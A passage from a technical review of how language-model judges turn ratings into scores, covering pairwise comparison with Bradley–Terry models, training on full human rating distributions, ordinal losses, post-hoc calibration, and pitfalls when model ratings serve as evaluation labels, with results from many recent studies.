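Survey respondents are supposed to differ, and the spread of their answers is part of what the researcher wants to know. When a judge rates an essay, its score probabilities should instead reflect uncertainty about that essay. Cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a realistic spread of opinion or accurate uncertainty.

Asking for percentages suits the first task. *SimBench* (2025) found that, for every instruction-tuned model tested, the percentages the model stated were closer to the human distribution of survey answers than its token probabilities were. Again, this result is about populations, not single items.

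SSR can be used for either task. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) applies it to statements meant to bridge the views of a party's members. But the realistic distributions in the purchase-intent study are weak evidence that SSR would rate such statements well, because a judge can match the human distribution while ignoring the items it rates.

The evidence on converting words to scores is more relevant to judges. In Vera Pichardo's tests, a language model converted written answers more accurately than embeddings did. In Maier and colleagues' study, follow-up rating was sometimes better and sometimes worse than SSR at ranking products. A developer who wants a judge to write before it scores should therefore compare follow-up rating and SSR on items with human ratings. SSR also needs new reference sentences for each quality, and its accuracy on one subject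 is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

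## Comparing items with each other, and training on human ratings

A judge that gives almost every essay a 4 may still be able to pick the better of two essays. A developer can therefore ask only for comparisons and calculate scores from the results. The other option is to train the judge on human ratings, so that its probabilities match the way people use the scale.

### From wins to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Each item i has an unknown score z(i), and the probability that i beats j is

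P(i beats j) = exp z(i) / (exp z(i) + exp z(j)).

The log odds that i beats j are therefore z(i) − z(j). A program searches for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Suppose a judge compares essays A, B and C many times. A beats B in 75 per cent of comparisons (odds of 3 to 1), and B beats C in 67 per cent (odds of 2 to 1). With C's score fixed at 0, B's score is ln 2, or 0.69, and A's is ln 2 + ln 3, or 1.79. The model then predicts that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. Real results rarely match such predictions exactly, so the program chooses the scores that best fit all the comparisons together. An item that wins every comparison has no best finite score, so programs often add a penalty for extreme scores.

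The judge never gives a number, so its tendency to favour certain numbers can't affect the scores. But the formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and three dreadful essays could get the same scores as three excellent ones. The spread of the scores is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how consistently the judge picks the same winner. To find out which essays deserve a pass, a teacher would still need human marks for a few of them.

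Comparing every pair of items also takes a lot of computation. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 items and 499,500 for 1,000. Developers usually compare each item with only a few others, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of items.

Judges may also favour a text because of its position or label. Licht and colleagues therefore presented every pair in four versions, covering each combination of text order and assignment of the labels "1" and "2". In one example, the probability of choosing the same text was 99.6, 30.1, 80.3 and 65.1 per cent across the four versions, and they used the average, 68.8 per cent.

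### Three sets of political texts

Licht and colleagues tested comparisons by having models measure fear in 334 survey answers about immigration, negativity in 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, and grandstanding (taking positions instead of seeking facts) in 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. People had already compared many pairs from each set, and the reference scores came from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices.

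Licht and colleagues report that comparing items with each other gave better measurements than plain direct ratings, which clustered on a few values. Their detailed results compare this method with expected scores. The table gives the results for two of the five models, with five examples in the prompt. The error is the root mean squared error after rescaling all scores to a 0 to 1 range.

| Model and texts | Rank correlation: comparisons | Rank correlation: expected score | Error: comparisons | Error: expected score |
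|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, immigration fear | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, immigration fear | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, negative advertisements | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grandstanding | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

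Licht and colleagues recommend expected scores because they rank the texts better and cost far less. On immigration fear and grandstanding, however, comparisons came closer to the reference scores, even though they ranked the texts less well. The test favours comparisons, because the reference scores also come from a Bradley–Terry model and probably have a similarly shaped distribution. Still, a researcher who cares about the distances between texts as well as their order has some reason to pay for comparisons.

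Averaging helps less when a model is very confident. On the immigration answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B both gave a 6 far more often than any other score. Averaging smoothed out the smaller model's ratings, but the larger one put so much probability on its first choice that its expected scores barely moved. Its expected scores for the advertisements also stayed bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1 on the rescaled range. It ordered the advertisements almost as well as Qwen2.5-72B, with a rank correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.92, but the spread of its scores was much less realistic, and its error was 0.25 compared with 0.17.

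The human reference was not perfect either. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers on which Qwen2.5-72B's expected scores and the reference scores differed strongly, and four people judged them without knowing which method had favoured which text. The majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the reference on one; the other 18 were ties or had no valid majority. Two of the four judges were co-authors of the study, and these were the most extreme disagreements, so the result is weak evidence about typical pairs. It suggests that some of the models' apparent errors come from noise in the human comparisons.

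### Small models trained on comparisons

Human comparisons can also serve as training data. Licht and colleagues trained models to give each text x a score r(x), using the loss

−ln σ(r(h) − r(l)),

where h is the text people chose, l is the other one, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the score calculated from the text. After training, the model scores each text by itself and needs no further comparisons.

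The table shows rank correlations for DeBERTa-v3-large, a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest models in the study.

| Training pairs | Immigration fear | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| All (2,729 to 32,308) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Best prompted model, no training | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

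Licht and colleagues conclude that training on 1,000 pairs can be enough to match or beat a prompted model. That was enough for DeBERTa on grandstanding, the hardest of the three qualities, but it needed 2,000 pairs on immigration fear and never quite matched the prompted model on the advertisements. A trained Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.86 on immigration fear with only 500 pairs. Training DeBERTa to predict the reference scores directly, without pairs, took more data and gave less stable errors.

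### Ranking search results

Many search engine researchers believe that language models are better at comparing items than at scoring them. Earlier studies had mostly tested this by comparing rankings with yes-or-no judgements of relevance, which put scoring at a disadvantage. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with longer scales. The models either scored each document separately or sorted lists of documents by relevance. The study measured success with NDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect order and gives most weight to the top of the first ten results.

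For GPT-4o, the average over ten public datasets was 0.527 with two scale points, 0.558 with three, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven, compared with 0.585 for ranking. Going from two points to eleven closed about three quarters of the gap with ranking, mostly with the first few extra points. The scores were plain direct ratings, so averaging over the score probabilities might have narrowed the gap further.

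Across four models and ten datasets, ranking was significantly better than the eleven-point scale in only 9 of 40 cases, all on the same three datasets. Some of the datasets have few queries, however, so differences that weren't significant may still be real.

Godfrey and colleagues also had models rank and score the documents in the same answer, which should improve the scores if comparing documents helps a model judge relevance. These scores distinguished relevant from irrelevant documents better than separate ratings did in 10 of the 40 cases, but worse in 15 or 17, depending on the measure.

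On two new datasets about American tax law, ranking did significantly better than scoring in nearly every test, although its advantage was slim for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had labelled these documents after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers. Memorisation may explain why the two methods looked more alike on public data. Tax questions may also suit ranking better. Ranking used about 3.4 times as many tokens as scoring.

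### Comparison texts with known scores

Developers often need an absolute score, for example to discard every summary below a certain quality. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, get one by comparing each text with a fixed set of others. A model first writes the worst and the best summary of an article that it can, then three more of intermediate quality. These five get the scores 1 to 5. The judge then says whether a new summary is better than, worse than or similar to each of them, and its score is

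s = Σ i [P(better than i) − P(worse than i)],

where the sum runs over the five scores. A summary that is certainly better than the first three, similar to the fourth and worse than the fifth gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 0 − 5 = 1. The possible scores run from −15 to 15, so they still need converting if the developer wants a number from 1 to 5.

The table shows the average rank correlation with human ratings when Llama-3-8B was the judge. The PairS method uses only comparisons between the texts.

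| Texts | Plain direct rating | Expected score (G-Eval) | PairS | Comparison with graded texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Chat replies | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Stories | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Using the graded texts worked better than direct rating on all three tasks, though only slightly better for summaries. The method depends on token probabilities. When Lawrence and colleagues instead sampled one verdict per comparison, the correlation for summaries fell to 0.09, and even 1,000 samples gave a slightly lower correlation than the probabilities did.

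Lawrence and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each article, or its equivalent in the other tasks, and then averaged them, so the correlations don't show that the scores work as absolute scores. They did not test whether a score of 5 means the same level of quality for two different articles, which a fixed threshold requires. The "worst possible" summary of one article may be much worse than that of another. The method also needs five new texts per article for each quality rated, and five comparisons per summary.

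### Training on all the ratings of an item

Suppose five people rate a summary 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The usual training label is the most frequent rating, and a judge does best on that label if it puts all its probability on 4. Across a dataset, such training rewards the judge for hiding the disagreement between raters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, train on the whole distribution instead, here 40 per cent on 3 and 60 per cent on 4. If p(k) is the share of people who gave the item a k, q(k) is the judge's probability and m is the most frequent human rating, their loss is

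α Σ p(k) ln [p(k) / q(k)] − (1 − α) ln q(m).

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The second part is the usual loss for a single label, which they keep because it makes training more stable. They set α to 0.8. A handful of ratings gives only a rough estimate of how people in general would rate an item, so they also shift p slightly during training, in the direction that increases the loss most.

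The results below are for news summaries rated from 1 to 5. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's modal score matched the most frequent human rating.

| Judge | Training | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 4.94 | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | most frequent rating | 0.74 | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all ratings | 0.52 | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 3.60 | 29.5% |
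| Llama-3.1-8B | most frequent rating | 0.59 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | all ratings | 0.51 | 47.8% |

Training of either kind reduced the KL divergence enormously, partly because this measure is very large when an untrained judge gives almost no probability to a score that people did use. Using all the ratings brought the distributions closer still but added only one or two points of accuracy. For Qwen, about half of that further improvement in KL divergence disappeared when Chen and colleagues left out the shifts in p.

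The human data may be flawed. Chen and colleagues describe the summaries as rated by both experts and crowd workers. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) examined the same dataset and found that in about half of the records the five crowd ratings were identical copies. The average crowd ratings were also almost uncorrelated with the average expert ratings. If the training target included the crowd ratings, the judges partly learned to reproduce noise.

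### Losses that take the order into account

The KL divergence treats the scores as unordered categories. So does cross-entropy, −Σ p(k) ln q(k), which differs from it only by an amount that the judge can't change. Two losses that respect the order use running totals. If F(k) is the judge's total probability for scores up to k, and G(k) is the share of people who gave a score up to k, then

ranked probability score = Σ (F(k) − G(k))²

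earth mover's distance = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|.

The earth mover's distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it has to move. Suppose everyone gives an item a 5, and two judges each put 60 per cent of the probability on 5.

| The other 40 per cent | Cross-entropy | Ranked probability score | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| on 4 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| on 1 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

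Cross-entropy sees no difference between the judges. Under the other two losses, the second judge does four times as badly.

The two ordered losses favour different predictions when each item has only one human rating. Suppose 60 per cent of people would give an item a 4 and the rest a 2, but the dataset contains only one randomly chosen person's rating. On average, the ranked probability score is lowest when the judge assigns 60 per cent to the 4 and 40 per cent to the 2, whereas the earth mover's distance is lowest when the judge puts everything on the 4, because the median minimises it. Training on single ratings with the earth mover's distance could therefore bring back the collapse that the training was meant to fix.

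In practice, the choice of loss has made only a modest difference. Lyu and colleagues trained the same system with the ranked probability score and with cross-entropy on eleven ordinal tasks. The average Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no overlap, was 0.370 with the ranked probability score and 0.389 with cross-entropy. But this distance ignores the order of the ratings. When the results were measured by the ranked probability score, which accounts for order, the improvement was only 0.002, and cross-entropy did better on three of the eleven tasks. If the ordered loss mainly helped the judge make smaller mistakes, one would expect the ranked probability score to show the larger improvement.

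Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, also found mixed results. They trained small models to predict how people would rate online comments for offensiveness, hate and toxicity, and checked whether the models could predict which comments people disagreed about. The correlation between predicted and actual variance was slightly higher with the earth mover's distance (0.39, 0.45 and 0.31, respectively) than with the KL divergence (0.37, 0.44 and 0.30). With the earth mover's distance, the size of the predicted variance was more accurate for offensiveness but less accurate for hate and toxicity.

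### Correcting a judge without retraining it

Lyu and colleagues leave the judge's own parameters as they are. At one layer of the model, a small trained component adds a correction to the activations, and the remaining layers then compute new score probabilities. If h is the vector of activations for an item, the corrected vector is

h′ = h + αVa,

where the columns of V are usually eight fixed directions, a says how far to move along each of them for this item, and α sets the overall strength. The component calculates a from the activations and the judge's original logits, so it needs no human ratings once training is over.

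They tested this on 14 tasks, 11 of them ordinal. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's probabilities and the human ratings was as follows:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.565 |
| Best correction of the output probabilities | 0.377 |
| Correction of the activations | 0.352 |
| Retraining with Chen and colleagues' loss | 0.338 |

The correction in the second row adjusts the judge's probabilities with a fitted formula, without using the model's internals. It gave 88 per cent of the improvement from correcting the activations. Retraining did better still on 13 of the 14 tasks, but it changes about 88 times as many parameters. On the largest ordinal dataset, the full training took about 189 minutes with the new method and 210 to 240 with retraining, so the saving in time was proportionally much smaller than the saving in parameters.

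Correcting the activations also improved the order of the items. On the ordinal tasks, the rank correlation between expected scores and average human ratings rose from 0.449 to 0.579, while the best of the other methods reached 0.474. The activations evidently contain information about quality that the original probabilities don't show. The comparison is uneven, though, because the other methods used 30 to 1,500 labelled items, while the new one used each full training set, the largest of which had over 14,000 items.

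A correction that uses only the final score can't add information in this way. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested quantile matching, which replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same position in the distribution. Suppose a judge gives half the items a 4 and half a 5, while people use all five scores equally often. The 4s become 3s and the 5s stay 5s. The ratings now cover more of the scale, but they still take only two values, and the items stay in the same order.

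Across five datasets and four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, quantile matching reduced the median error by 31 per cent, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced the earth mover's distance from the human distribution by 28 per cent. The median rank correlation was 0.494 both before and after matching. A version that keeps each item's score probabilities matched the human distribution slightly better.

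### How much human data the methods need

Ranking items by a judge's comparisons requires no human data, but connecting the ranking to an absolute scale requires some. The training methods need much more human data, as the table shows.

| Method | Human data in these studies | Access to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scores from a judge's comparisons | none for a ranking | its answers |
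| Small model trained on comparisons | 500 to 2,000 pairs, sometimes more | none |
| Quantile matching | 100 to 200 rated items | its answers |
| Correcting the activations | 216 to about 18,000 items, mostly with three to five ratings each | all layers |
| Retraining on all ratings | thousands of items with several ratings each | permission to train it |

Quantile matching gains little from a larger sample, but very small samples are risky. In Subasic and colleagues' tests of methods that learn from a few ratings at a time, stopping after 200 items gave about the same error as using all of them, and stopping after 100 was about 2 per cent worse. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested a simpler rescaling of judges' scores and found no benefit distinguishable from zero with fewer than about 40 rated items. Putting the same items into the prompt as examples worked better. No correction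 worked well on a dataset in which every item had its own marking criteria, because a single adjustment can't suit them all.

Chen and colleagues point out that most datasets have only one rating per item. Even three ratings can't show much about disagreement, since each score's share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. A judge that knew exactly how people in general would rate each item would still appear wrong on many of them. Data collected for one task may also not help with another. Lyu and colleagues found in early tests that their corrections transferred poorly between tasks, and the retrained direct-decision models similarly improved mainly on the scales they were trained on.

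## Using model ratings as evaluation labels

An evaluation label is a rating treated as an item's measured value, for example to decide which of two chatbots is better or which essays pass. Collapsed ratings can distort these decisions even when the judge agrees with people on most items. Ratings with a realistic spread may still not be useful labels.

### Two judges that fail in opposite ways

Suppose people would give half of system X's answers a 4 and half a 5, but 90 per cent of system Y's answers a 4 and 10 per cent a 5. The true means are 4.5 and 4.1. A judge that gives every answer a 4 rates the two systems as equal. Rescaling its ratings later cannot separate the systems, because any formula turns equal ratings into equal results.

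A judge could also ignore the answers and draw each rating at random from the human histogram, which is 70 per cent 4s and 30 per cent 5s when both systems supply equally many answers. Its ratings would match the human distribution, apart from chance variation, but they would be worthless as labels because both systems would average about 4.3 and chance would decide which scored higher. Simulated shoppers without demographic details came close to this, since their answers had a realistic spread but contained little information about which products people preferred.

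The constant judge matches the human rating on 70 per cent of answers and the histogram judge on 58 per cent (0.7² + 0.3²). The 70 per cent is the share of 4s in the sample, so it would rise to 95 per cent if 95 per cent of the answers deserved a 4. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each score, is 0 for both judges.

The table shows what labels have to get right for different uses.

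| Use | What the labels must get right | Constant judge | Histogram judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking answers | their order | ties everywhere | random order |
| Comparing two systems | the difference between their means | no difference | no difference, apart from chance |
| Absolute level of the whole set | the mean | 0.3 too low | correct |
| Pass or fail | the side of the pass mark each answer is on | perfect at 4, fails everything at 5 | perfect at 4, wrong on 42% at 5 |
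| Share of 5s in the whole set | the rating distribution | 0% instead of 30% | correct |
| Training signal | which response to the same prompt is better | no signal | noise |

A collapsed judge can therefore be good enough if the decision does not depend on the levels it merges. The histogram judge is accurate only on figures for the whole set, and only because it was given the human histogram. It would get the share of 5s wrong for each system and for any new set of answers with a different mix.

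Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, similarly recommends reporting three results side by side: the error in the mean, the error on individual items and the match between the distributions. One of Morandi's arguments for this is mistaken, because quantile matching never changes the order of the items. It therefore cannot give a high corrected score to an item with a low original score, or the reverse, as Morandi warns it may. The weakness of quantile matching is that it keeps the judge's order even when that order is wrong.

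Partly collapsed ratings understate differences. If a judge scores only half of the 5s correctly and gives the rest a 4, X averages 4.25 and Y 4.05, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about 2.8 times as many answers as with human ratings.

Expected scores may recover part of the lost difference. If the judge gives a 5 a 40 per cent probability for answers that deserve a 5 and a 10 per cent probability for the others, with the rest on a 4, the expected scores average 4.25 for X and 4.13 for Y. The order is correct, but the gap is less than a third of its true size.

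### Ties between answers to the same prompt

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest rating. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67 per cent of pairs.

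The ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the highest-rated response achieved only 21 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice. This method picked the best response for 32 per cent of prompts, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The correlation was misleading because it mixed differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt. All the responses to an easy prompt tend to be good, so a judge that could only tell easy prompts from hard ones could have a high correlation across the whole dataset without helping to choose between responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's data, 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's ratings was between prompts. Within prompts, the correlation with the reference scores was only 0.27.

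Asking GPT-5 to compare responses directly recovered much of the missing information. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 60 to 4 per cent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21 to 61 per cent. GPT-5 picked a winner in 98 per cent of the 3,662 pairs it had rated equal despite different reference scores, and about 79 per cent of those picks were right. The overall gain is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Landesberg found that the benefit was less reliable when the judge had to choose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons.

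Comparisons can also produce many ties if the prompt allows them. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared a more relevant search result with a less relevant one and declared a tie in 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When they picked a winner, they were right at least 85 per cent of the time. Forbidding ties would make them decide the hardest pairs too, and they would probably be less accurate on those.

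When a judge gives several outputs the same rating, the result can depend on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) used a judge to choose between attempts to convert images of tables into structured text. Among pairs of attempts that clearly differed in accuracy, the judge tied 42 per cent on one dataset and 24 per cent on another. When it picked the best of eight attempts for each of 40 tables, it captured 14 per cent of the possible improvement if ties went to the earliest attempt, 6 per cent if they went to the latest and 19 per cent if they were broken at random. None of these results was distinguishable from random choice, although 40 tables are too few to rule out a small benefit.

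### Pass marks

When many ratings fall on one number, a small change in the pass mark can change the pass rate a lot. With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave 93 per cent of conference papers an 8, so raising the pass mark from 8 to 9 would lower its pass rate by 93 percentage points. The same change would lower the human reviewers' pass rate by about 10 points.

Severity also matters more for pass marks than for rankings. In Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian exam essays, Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays an average of 148 points lower than humans did, on a scale of 0 to 1000. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all essays passed on the human score but failed on Nova Lite's. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct the average difference lowered this share to 10 per cent but raised the share that wrongly passed from 1 to 16 per cent, so Nova Lite still misclassified about a quarter of all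 essays.

The human scores in that dataset are imperfect, so Sunkavalli repeated the test on English essays that two trained raters had scored, treating one rater's scores as correct. The uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11 and 86 per cent of all essays, with a median of 66 per cent, while the other human rater wrongly failed 4 per cent.

An overall agreement figure can hide such errors, as it did at the ends of the scale in GPT-5's scores for clock drawings.

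### Depression ratings from 880 raters

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) studied what happens when a score decides who receives further assessment. The study used interview transcripts from 189 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 each. A total of 10 or more is a positive screen.

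Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats, transcript versions and ways of turning probabilities into scores, and treated each of the 880 combinations as one rater. The raters were not unanimous about any participant. One participant had a questionnaire score of 5, well below the threshold, but half of the raters gave a positive screen.

Many of the raters were nevertheless good at ranking people. Lin measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen participant with a positive questionnaire screen gets a higher score than one with a negative screen, where guessing gives 0.5. Even among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two raters picked at random disagreed about 40 per cent of participants.

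Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B show how this can happen. Their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, about 30 would have a positive screen. Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of those 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Mistral flagged more people because it gave higher scores, which the AUC doesn't reflect because it depends only on the order of the scores.

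Lin also divided the variance of the scores by source. The choice of model accounted for 30.0 per cent of the variance, and stable differences between participants for 10.5 per cent. Counting every component that involved the participant, such as one model scoring a particular person unusually high, raised the participants' share to only 31 per cent. The analysis used expected scores, so rounding to the most likely answer cannot explain these results.

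Some of the influential choices had no clinical meaning. When the models answered with the letters A to D, reversing the letters changed the share of flagged people by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 points in one case.

To find out whether raters disagreed about how many people to flag or about which ones, Lin used the identity

P(A ≠ B) = |p(A) − p(B)| + 2 min[P(A only), P(B only)],

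where p(A) and p(B) are the shares that raters A and B flag, and "A only" means that A flags a person and B does not. If one rater flags 24 per cent and another 80 per cent, they must disagree about at least 56 per cent of people. Among the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, such differences accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement.

Even with the thresholds adjusted so that each rater flagged the same number of people, two raters still disagreed on 18 per cent of participants. Almost a third of the people flagged by one rater were not flagged by the other.

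Lin then used the questionnaire scores of 40 participants to set a separate threshold for each rater, so that each rater flagged the same share of those 40 as the questionnaire did. Among the other participants, disagreement fell from 40 to 20 per cent, and accuracy rose from 61 to 75 per cent. But about 70 per cent of participants screened negative, so even a rater that flagged nobody would be right about 70 per cent of the time.

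In 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, suitable raters again disagreed on 40 per cent of participants. But the amount of disagreement depends on which raters are included. It was 31 per cent among 44 raters that used conventional instructions, numerical answers and expected scores. It was 12 per cent among the 75 suitable raters that also identified at least 70 per cent of positive screens and 70 per cent of negative screens, but selecting those raters required the questionnaire results. All the models were open, had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so the study does not show how much the strongest current models would disagree. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so it is not known whether they would have agreed more often.

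### Estimating severity and unequal steps

When several judges rate the same items, a statistical model can estimate how severe each one is and how the panel uses the scale. The many-facet Rasch model, which Cong and colleagues fitted to ratings of summaries, gives the probability of each score. On a scale that starts at 0,

P(k) ∝ exp Σ [θ − δ − ρ − τ(m)],

where the sum runs from m = 1 to k and is 0 for the lowest score. Here θ again stands for the item's quality, δ for the criterion, ρ for the judge's severity and τ(m) for the step up to score m.

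The table shows the results for an item in the middle of a three-point scale, with θ − δ = 0.

| Judge | Step difficulties | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (ρ = 0) | −1 and 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Severe (ρ = 1) | −1 and 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Neutral (ρ = 0) | 1 and −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

In the last row, the step to the top score is easier than the step to the middle one. Psychometricians call such steps disordered. The middle score is then never the most likely, whatever the item's quality, so greedy decoding would never produce it.

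In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found disordered steps when nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. The steps were in order for sentiment and respect but badly disordered for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with each other on the violence question (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so agreement between judges does not show that the scale works as intended.

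Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging answers whose steps are out of order. The dataset's creators had already merged answers to several questions after people rated the comments, so the problem also occurs with human ratings. Merging makes the scale easier to interpret, but it loses some distinctions and cannot recover any that the judges failed to make.

The model can also detect biases that an average would hide. All nine language models were more likely than the median human rater to describe comments as hateful. Reversing the order of the questions almost halved the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Yet a scale built only from the language models' ratings ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

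Ordinal regression is a related method. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use the form

ln [P(score ≤ j) / P(score > j)] = c(j) − φ,

where c(j) is the cut-point between scores j and j + 1, and φ is the item's position on a hidden scale. The position depends on who graded the answer and which system wrote it:

φ = β₀ + β(grader) + β(system).

A single regression on human and model ratings of the same answers can estimate both how harshly the model judge scores and how much the systems differ. Adding a term for each combination of grader and system tests whether the judge favours a particular system. These terms matter most when comparing systems, because being equally harsh on both does not change their order. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the method on simulated data, so their examples do not show how common these biases are.

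In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) combined ratings and comparisons in one statistical model. They applied it to GPT-4's judgments in the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench and found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers and answers from OpenAI's own models. Correcting for these and other effects reversed the order of one pair of systems in ten, a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between the corrected and uncorrected rankings. The apparent favouritism towards OpenAI's models is hard to interpret, because they may have been better in ways the statistical model did not capture. The evidence that the corrected ranking was more accurate comes only from simulations, where the true ranking was known.

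These models have limits that better fitting cannot remove. If all judges are too lenient by the same amount, we cannot detect it from their ratings alone, because the model counts the extra points as item quality. Setting the zero point requires human ratings. If every judge gives a 4 to both a good answer and a very good one, the model will estimate the same quality for both.

### Items without a single right score

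Most tests of language-model judges assume that every item has one correct score, usually the average or most frequent human rating. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam where this assumption fails. Three examiners gave the same essay a 1, a 7 and an 8, because the regulations did not settle how to mark it. Three language models gave it between 5.5 and 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, although no examiner gave it a mark in that range.

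Choosing judges by their agreement with the average rewards this behaviour. Two of the three examiners interpreted the regulations similarly, so the average is closer to their view. A judge that consistently applied the other examiner's interpretation would have low agreement with the average and would not be selected.

Disagreement can also come from forcing people to choose one answer when they find several acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with response sets, where raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose that under forced choice, 40 per cent of raters call a comment toxic and 60 per cent call it not toxic. If 30 per cent of the second group would also accept "toxic", then 58 per cent of all raters accept that label. With a threshold of one half, the comment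 is labelled toxic under response sets but not under forced choice.

Guerdan and colleagues showed the effect on online comments with five language models as judges. Their data contained only forced choices, so they tried several values for the share of people who would also have accepted "toxic". At a share of zero, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people on 61 per cent of comments and Mistral Small on 6 per cent. At a share of 40 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people on 42 per cent of comments and Mistral Small on 100 per cent, probably because Mistral Small called nearly every comment toxic and nearly every comment counted as toxic at that share. The choice of judge can therefore depend on something the usual human labels do not record, although the example does not show that Mistral Small is a good judge.

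The later version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges selected by their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31 per cent worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical gap may be much smaller.

Collecting more ratings for each item also helps. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, decisions based on one human rating differed from those of the whole population on 30 per cent of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tested.

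Disagreement between language-model judges is a poor substitute for disagreement between people. Cong and colleagues measured how far ratings of each summary strayed from what their Rasch model predicted, separately for people and for 17 language models. The two measures correlated at only 0.15. When they kept just the expert raters and the larger language models, the two groups agreed fairly well on quality (rank correlation 0.69) but not on difficulty (0.09). The language models' ratings strayed most on factual consistency, and people's on coherence. Sending human reviewers only the items on which model judges disagree would therefore miss many that people find difficult.

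### Correcting averages with a small human sample

People can rate a small random sample of the items, and the judge's average error on that sample can correct its average on the whole set. This is called prediction-powered inference. If J is the judge's rating and H the human one,

corrected mean = mean of J over all items − mean of (J − H) over the labelled items.

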